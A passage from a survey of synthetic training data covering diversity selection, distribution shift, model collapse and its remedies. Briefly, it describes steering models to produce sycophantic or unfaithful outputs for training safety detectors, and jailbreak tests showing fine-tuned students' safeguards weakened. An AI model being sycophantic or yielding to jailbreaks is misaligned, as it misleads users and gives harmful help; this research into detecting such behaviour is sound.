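The benefit of variety can depend on the test even when the student model and the data pool stay the same. Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQ*, had one Gemma model write new problems from 7,500 seed problems in the MATH benchmark, and a smaller one attempt each new problem 16 times. They score a problem's quality by its difficulty, as 1 minus its solve rate, or 0 if the solve rate is below 10% or above 90%. They measure diversity by the skills the problems require, such as algebra or factoring.

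One experiment started with about 150,000 solvable problems, each with one correct solution, and compared student models trained on equal-sized sets selected from them in different ways. Selecting for difficulty worked better than selecting for diversity on MATH, the familiar test, but diversity worked better on AIME, a harder competition. With 96 attempts per problem, the student trained on the diverse set solved 25% of the AIME problems at least once, compared with 19% for a student trained on a random set. Selecting for both difficulty and diversity gave the best results on both tests at nearly every training set size.

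The advantage on AIME wasn't clear with fewer than 16 attempts. Diversity seems to have widened the range of problems that the student model could occasionally solve, without making it more reliable on the first try. A developer whose users see only one answer would benefit less. Each AIME exam has only 15 problems, so a gap of six points may come from very few of them.

A second experiment seems to contradict the first. Havrilla and colleagues compared ways of generating problems, rather than ways of selecting them, using 320,000 problems from each method. The data from the method designed for diversity covered about 3,000 combinations of skills, while the data from simple random sampling of seeds covered about 2,000. But the student trained on the data from random sampling scored higher on both MATH (47% against 44%) and AIME.

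The two results are compatible because the second experiment didn't hold correctness or the number of usable examples fixed. The first chose varied examples from a sound pool, which helped the student. The second pushed the generator towards variety by using the hardest new problems for each combination of skills as further seeds, and those problems were the most likely to be faulty. Faulty seeds tended to produce more faulty problems, and fewer of the results were usable for training.

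### Varied data that misses the target

Generated data can be more varied than real data and still train a worse student model. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) built seven datasets of equal size for each of two tasks. For answering questions about long texts, they lowered diversity by replacing some questions with paraphrases of others. For completing five-sentence stories, they changed the number of topics in the prompts. They measured diversity by the share of five-word sequences that were distinct, and performance by the student's loss on real examples.

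In the main experiment, more varied generated data led to lower loss on both tasks. But students trained on real data always did better, even when the generated stories were more varied than the real ones. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, meaning the generated stories differed from real ones in length and content. The KL divergence between generated and real data was between 2.5 and 3.0 for the stories and about 0.01 or less for the questions.

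Distribution shift explains the gap between generated and real stories better than it explains the differences among the generated sets. The more varied sets were generally further from the real stories, yet they trained better students. Variety helped, but not enough to make up for the shift. The loss also measures how well a student predicts the exact words of human stories, so it penalises a different style even if the stories are good.

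The effect of adding generated data to a small amount of real data depended on the task. Adding generated question–answer pairs to about 2,200 real ones helped, although a model with one billion parameters got worse when 80% of the data was generated. That model also gained more from the less varied additions. Adding generated stories to 2,000 real ones gradually made the student models worse, even though it made the dataset more diverse.

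The effect of diversity may also depend on the size of the model being trained. In a further experiment with question sets of different sizes, a model with 124 million parameters did worse as diversity increased, while the larger model improved at first and then declined. Zhu and colleagues suggest that small models already struggle with long texts, and that varied questions make the data even harder to fit.

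### Diversity as one requirement among several

A safety detector needs examples of bad behaviour, but well-trained models rarely produce any. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, produced them by adding a vector v to a model's activations while it was writing:

h ← h + λv

In the simplest version, v is the average difference between the activations for 128 bad responses and 128 good ones, and λ sets the steering strength. Stronger steering generally made the target behaviour more common, but the text became less coherent and the responses were usually less varied.

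Deshpande and colleagues tested four behaviours, four ways of computing v and seven strengths, for a total of 112 configurations. For each one, they replaced the bad examples in a detector's training data with steered ones and kept the good examples. Only 29 of the 112 detectors did better than a detector trained on examples from ordinary prompting. Of these, 19 were for unfaithfulness (contradicting or going beyond a source text), 8 for sycophancy, 2 for hallucination and none for toxicity.

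They then looked for a score that could predict a good detector before training. Their proposal is the harmonic mean of steering success, coherence and diversity, which is low if any of the three is low. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of only 0.25. The table gives correlations with detector performance for two of the behaviours:

| Score | Sycophancy | Unfaithfulness |
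|---|---|---|
| Success alone | −0.41 | −0.57 |
| Success and coherence | 0.38 | −0.05 |
| Success, coherence and n-gram diversity | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Adding diversity to the score made the correlation positive for all four behaviours, but it never exceeded 0.49, so the score explains at most about a quarter of the variation between detectors. With 28 configurations per behaviour, a correlation below about 0.37 can't be distinguished from zero. For unfaithfulness, coherence alone predicted better (0.60) than any combination that included diversity.

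The combined score did better in a follow-up that steered only one layer of the model at a time, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.65. That test covered only 24 configurations for one behaviour, so it is reasonable to check diversity when choosing settings, but this does not replace training a detector and testing it.

### When added variety helps

Added variety is most likely to help when the current data leaves out skills the student will need and the new examples are correct. The benefit should be larger on unfamiliar tests. If the test closely resembles the seeds and the data isn't badly repetitive, more examples or harder ones are probably a better use of the budget.

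Varying names, settings or wording may not help a student model that has to learn new methods of reasoning. It can still help with other tasks, as it did for the AttrPrompt classifiers, which have to recognise a topic in many contexts.

More variety makes the student model worse when it brings more wrong answers or makes the data less relevant to its purpose, and possibly when the student is too small to fit the data. The most direct way to test whether variety helps is to train one student on a diverse selection and another on a random selection of the same size from the same pool, with similar difficulty and length. If the first student doesn't score higher on the tests that matter, a higher diversity score doesn't justify using the diverse selection.

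## Training on model output over many generations

Model collapse can happen when each model in a chain trains on the output of the one before. It differs from mode collapse, in which a single generator has learned to favour a few kinds of answer. Model collapse can happen even if no model in the chain favours familiar answers, because every finite sample leaves something out, and the next model can't learn what is missing from its training data.

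*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, the models lose rare cases. In late collapse, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

### The simplest case

Suppose the "model" is a normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean and a variance. A researcher fits it to 100 real measurements, draws 100 new values from the fitted curve, fits a second curve to those, and so on. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. For n values with average x̄, the fitted variance is:

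(1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

This is slightly too small on average, because it measures distances from the sample's own average, and the values always lie closer to that than to the true mean. Its expected value is (1 − 1/n) times the variance of the curve that produced the sample. With n = 100, each generation loses 1%:

expected variance after t generations = 0.99^t × original variance

After 100 generations, an average of 37% of the original variance is left. A few runs with large variances pull up that average, and the typical run keeps only about 13%. The distribution's mean also drifts, because every sample is slightly off-centre and nothing corrects the accumulated errors. It typically ends up about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from where it started.

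Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, so the expected variance stays constant. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of it. In the example, the typical run would have about 36% of its original variance after 100 generations, while a few runs with very large variance would keep the average at 100%.

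The same thing happens with categories. If an item makes up 1% of the data, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it. A model that copies the sample's proportions then gives the item a probability of zero, so it never returns. Eventually only one item is left, and each item's chance of being the one left equals its original share. A chain that starts with 80% river metaphors and 20% thief metaphors therefore has an 80% chance of ending with only river metaphors and a 20% chance of ending with only thief metaphors.

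Larger samples slow the loss of rare items, but the number of copies of an item matters more than the size of the dataset. If a million examples contain an average of three copies of a certain kind of problem, about one generation in 20 will have none.

Increasing the number of samples fast enough with each generation can stop the loss of variance. If generation t has 100 · t² values, the expected variance of the fitted bell curve never falls below about 98% of its original value. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes a harder case, in which every fit has a small bias and growth slower than t² isn't enough.

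### The first large demonstration

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect in OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and had it generate 64 more tokens after every 64-token block in the training set. They trained the next model on the resulting artificial dataset, which was the same size as the original. They ran the whole chain five times.

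Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced perplexity on real text from 115 to 34. When later generations kept none of the original data, the models lost "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This probably means that perplexity rose by 20 to 28, since a perplexity of 20 to 28 would be better than the first model's 34. When each generation kept a random 10% of the original data, performance got only slightly worse.

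The text itself deteriorated more visibly. The first model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a muddled paragraph on architecture. The ninth-generation model continued the same passage with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Penalising repeated phrases did not help, and perplexity doubled.

The design probably exaggerates the problem because the models generated text by beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial continuations at each step. This favours typical text in every generation, adding to the losses from finite sampling.

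### Adding data instead of replacing it

In that chain, each model's output replaced most or all of the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that this is unrealistic, because developers usually add new data to what they already have. They analysed linear regression, where a model predicts a number from d inputs. Each generation adds T examples, which the latest model has labelled with random noise of variance σ². The expected error of the nth model is:

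σ²d / (T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the error can't grow by more than 64% however long the chain. The terms shrink because generation i contributes only 1/i of the dataset, so its noise shifts the fit by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. If new data replaces the old, the sum becomes n. If the dataset grows but contains no real data, the sum becomes roughly 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which keeps growing slowly.

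| Generation | Replace old data | Growing set, synthetic only | Add to real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |

(Errors are multiples of the first model's error.)

The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, that T is at least d + 2, and that the original examples stay in the set.

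Small language models behaved similarly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Loss on held-out stories rose over the generations when they replaced the existing data with model output, and stayed level or fell when they added the output to the existing data. Growing the dataset without keeping any original stories slowed the rise in loss but didn't stop it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, not of human writing in particular.

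Limiting the error also doesn't guarantee variety. In a parallel experiment with images of faces, adding data greatly slowed the rise in error, but the generated faces still lost minor details such as glasses.

### The effect of sampling temperature

Lowering the temperature makes a model produce its most likely outputs more often, and training on those outputs passes the shift to the next model. If a model writes about rivers 80% of the time and thieves 20%, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 reduces the thieves to 12%. If the next model learns those proportions exactly and the process repeats, thieves fall to 1.7% after three rounds and 0.03% after five. Larger samples can't prevent this loss, because it comes from the lowered temperature rather than sampling error.

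In *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026) found that keeping the old data may not be enough when the new data is sampled at a temperature below 1. They trained a small language model on three novels and measured how fast its validation loss rose per generation. The rise was negligible at a temperature of 1 but about 90 times as fast at 0.7. Gerstgrasser and colleagues had seen no harm from adding data even at 0.3, perhaps because they ran fewer generations. The difference matters in practice because, as Benati and colleagues point out, people almost never generate text at a temperature of exactly 1.

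One proposed remedy is to train each model partly on its own high-temperature samples, which stops probabilities from shrinking towards zero. This kept the small model stable but only slowed the decline in GPT-2. After 15 generations, GPT-2's perplexity was about 980 with the remedy and 1,960 without it, and the model was useless in both cases.

### Whether a small synthetic share does harm

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the result for added data. They found that even 1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. They also analysed linear regression, and with many examples per parameter their test error is approximately:

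σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the total number of examples, p is the synthetic share and c² measures how far the synthetic labels are from the true ones. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows but the second doesn't, so the error levels off at p²c² unless the synthetic share falls towards zero. Giving the synthetic examples less weight doesn't prevent this unless the weight also goes to zero.

Both results are right because they assume different generators. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the previous fitted model, which becomes more accurate as each generation gets more data. Dohmatob and colleagues use a source with a fixed error, and they count any data from the wrong distribution as synthetic, even if a person wrote it. The two papers also define "collapse" differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues mean an error that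 stops falling. *Position* (2025) attributes much of the confusion in this field to such shifts in definition, including shifts within an early version of the paper by Shumailov and colleagues.

At 1%, the limit is also very low. It equals c²/10,000, so if σ² and c² are equal, it matters only once there are about 10,000 examples per parameter. With less data, even poor synthetic examples can help. Take 100 parameters, σ² = 1 and c² = 0.1:

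| Real examples | Error with real data only | Error after adding an equal number of synthetic examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.0255 |

The same data that reduces the error by a quarter in the first case makes it about 25 times as large in the second.

The evidence from language models is weaker than the theory. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of stories from an existing dataset and stories generated by a small model. Moderate shares of generated stories slowed the improvement, but the researchers only expected a plateau and did not report one. (Another language model had written the "real" stories here too.)

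The order of the training data also matters. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, prove that the lower limit on error remains when a model trains on real and synthetic examples in random order, but disappears when it trains on the synthetic data before the real data. The updates on real data then move the parameters back towards the true values. This too is a result about linear models.

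### One real data point per generation

In May 2026, Live Science reported that a single human-made data point can prevent model collapse. The research first appeared in the preprint *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025). It concerns exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the normal and Poisson distributions.

The single point is not a one-off addition. In the mathematics, every generation trains on M values from the previous model and m values from outside, and the striking case is m = 1. Without a prior (an assumption about the parameters built into the fit), and provided the result can be normalised, the chain settles into a state where the probability of the parameters θ is proportional to:

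exp(−2m · KL(q‖θ))

Here q is the outside source. M does not appear in the formula, so one outside value still has an effect among a million synthetic ones.

One outside value per generation keeps the chain from drifting away completely, but a usefully accurate model needs many more. The formula has the same form as the uncertainty left after fitting a model to 2m real values. Suppose the model estimates only the mean of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With one outside value per generation, the estimate keeps fluctuating around the truth with a typical error of 0.71, no matter how much synthetic data there is. With 100 outside values among a far larger synthetic set, the typical error is 0.07.

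A prior alone can also sometimes prevent collapse. It worked in a model of interacting magnetic spins but failed for a Poisson distribution. One outside value per generation prevented collapse in the Poisson case. Jangjoo and colleagues warn that large neural networks have far more parameters relative to their data than the theory assumes.

### Ignoring tokens the model already predicts

*AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) describes a second remedy, from a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence*. The method and its main figure match those in *ForTIFAI* (2025), which changes the training loss. Normally, a token to which the model gives probability p adds −log p to the loss. Truncated cross-entropy sets this to zero when p is above a threshold such as 0.9. A model's own output contains many such high-probability tokens, so skipping them reduces the model's tendency to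 become more confident with every round.

The method let models tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse, but did not prevent it. Over six rounds of training on WikiText, accuracy fell with every loss function tested, but less with this one and with focal loss, a related method that gives predictions less weight the more confident they are. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) reports that focal loss leaves a self-trained model underconfident, although adjusting a single temperature largely corrects this.

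### What a checker changes

A reliable checker brings in information that the generator lacks. If it rejects every wrong answer, errors can't build up from one generation to the next. But rejection alone doesn't preserve variety. A filter can remove rare cases, as in the earlier example, and a generator can learn to pass the checker by writing only easy examples.

*FORMAL DISCO* (Poesia, Henniger and colleagues, 2026) combined a checker with selection for variety. The system writes programs in languages such as Dafny, where a program comes with a precise statement of what it should do and a verifier proves that it does. One worker model drafts a program, a second repairs errors that the verifier reports, and a third extends programs that pass. Each draft starts from a random GitHub project description and up to two excerpts from the language's manual.

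Claude models produced the first set of programs. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters then trained on the successful attempts, generated more programs, and repeated this for up to five rounds. The selection of training examples uses four features: the number of logical annotations per method, the size of lemmas (helper proofs), the arrangement of loops and the size of methods. For each feature, a program's surprisal is:

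surprisal = −log(share of programs with the same value)

If 60% of the programs have no loops and 5% have one loop inside another, the surprisal is 0.7 bits for the first group and 4.3 bits for the second. The dataset's entropy is its average surprisal, so programs with high surprisal contribute most to variety. The system ranks the programs on each feature, takes each program's best rank, and trains only on the top third of successful examples.

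Entropy generally rose from round to round on all four features. By the last round it exceeded that of Claude's programs in every case except lemma size in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust code. The Qwen workers also succeeded more often, eventually matching or beating Claude at each of the three jobs. A Qwen model trained on these programs to add missing annotations solved 43% of the problems in one benchmark on the first attempt, up from 8.7%.

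These results show that repeated training on model output doesn't have to reduce variety, but the measured gains are in the features the system selected for. The system didn't select for variety in annotations, and in Dafny its annotations were still less varied than those in programs written by humans or Claude. The ablation experiments also don't compare selecting verified programs by surprisal with selecting them at random, so it is uncertain how much selection by surprisal contributes.

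Much of the variety in subject matter came from the GitHub descriptions. When Poesia and colleagues had Claude write programs without them, entropy in the words naming the subject fell from 8.1 to 5.9 bits. Claude repeatedly wrote textbook exercises such as stacks and search trees, and its success rate fell from 23% to 13%.

The method may not transfer to stories or advice, because selecting rare examples is safe only if the rare ones are correct. Suppose 5% of the texts a judge model accepts are faulty, and all the faulty ones are among the rarest third. Training on only that third would raise the share of faulty texts to 15%. The next generator would learn to repeat those faults, and the judge might accept them again. A formal verifier avoids this problem, but it proves only that a program meets its stated requirements, which may be trivial.

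### Mixing source models

Using several generators might preserve variety when no checker exists. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) tested this over a single generation in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*. They took about 15,000 questions with human answers and generated two alternative sets of answers, one from a Llama model alone and one from four models of similar size. They fine-tuned Llama models on each set and compared the results.

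To measure how far the fine-tuned models had moved, they computed the original Llama's perplexity on the new outputs. A low value means that the text is highly predictable to the original model. They also measured self-preference when the models judged summaries (0 means none). The table gives results for students trained on data from models of about their own size:

| Training data | Perplexity, 8B student | Perplexity, 70B student | Self-preference, 8B | Self-preference, 70B |
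|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.30 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| One source model | 1.26 | 1.15 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Four source models | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Human answers | 2.68 | 2.41 | −0.01 | 0.06 |

Training students on one model's output narrowed their own output slightly, while training them on output from four models widened it. The students trained on four models also predicted human text better. But four models trained on similar material are a weak substitute for human writers. The mixture closed less than a tenth of the perplexity gap between one model's output and human data, and differences in meaning were small throughout.

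The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources, because the single source was always a Llama model and often the student itself. A single teacher from another family might have done as well as the mixture.

The effect on safety depended on the size of the source models. Schaffelder and Gatt gave the students harmful requests combined with jailbreak prompts, and counted answers that were both harmful and well written. With small source models, training on a single source was riskier than training on a mixture. For the 70B student, larger source models reduced the risk from a single source but increased the risk from a mixture. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that students may learn conflicting rules about what to refuse from several large models. A Llama model judged both harm and quality, so any preference it had for familiar text could have affected these results. Training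 on human data also weakened the students' safeguards, but the resulting harmful answers tended to be of lower quality.

### Which conditions current pipelines meet

Most of the pipelines in the earlier sections run for one generation, with a fixed teacher and a new student, so the teacher's errors and habits pass to the student once but don't compound. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) supports this in theory. In a network of models that learn from one another, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing, as long as its sources are anchored to stable data.

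Large developers also tend to add data instead of replacing it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Llama's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion over three versions. Nobody knows how much of the newer web text came from models, so a developer can't easily hold the share of human text constant. The order of training is less favourable, because developers usually pretrain on mostly human text and then tune on synthetic responses, and Li and Zou removed the lower limit on error with the reverse order.

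Self-play systems run for several rounds, so errors can compound in systems such as R-Zero, which have no outside source of correction. Some other systems use outside information, such as documents, real problems or the results of running code.

Few pipelines draw on many source models; GRA, which rotates among five, is an exception. Reliable checkers exist mainly for code, formal proofs and mathematics with known answers.

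According to Live Science, nobody had seen model collapse in a deployed system as of May 2026. A developer comes closest to the conditions for it by repeatedly training a model on its own stories, advice or conversation, sampling at a low temperature, and discarding the earlier data.
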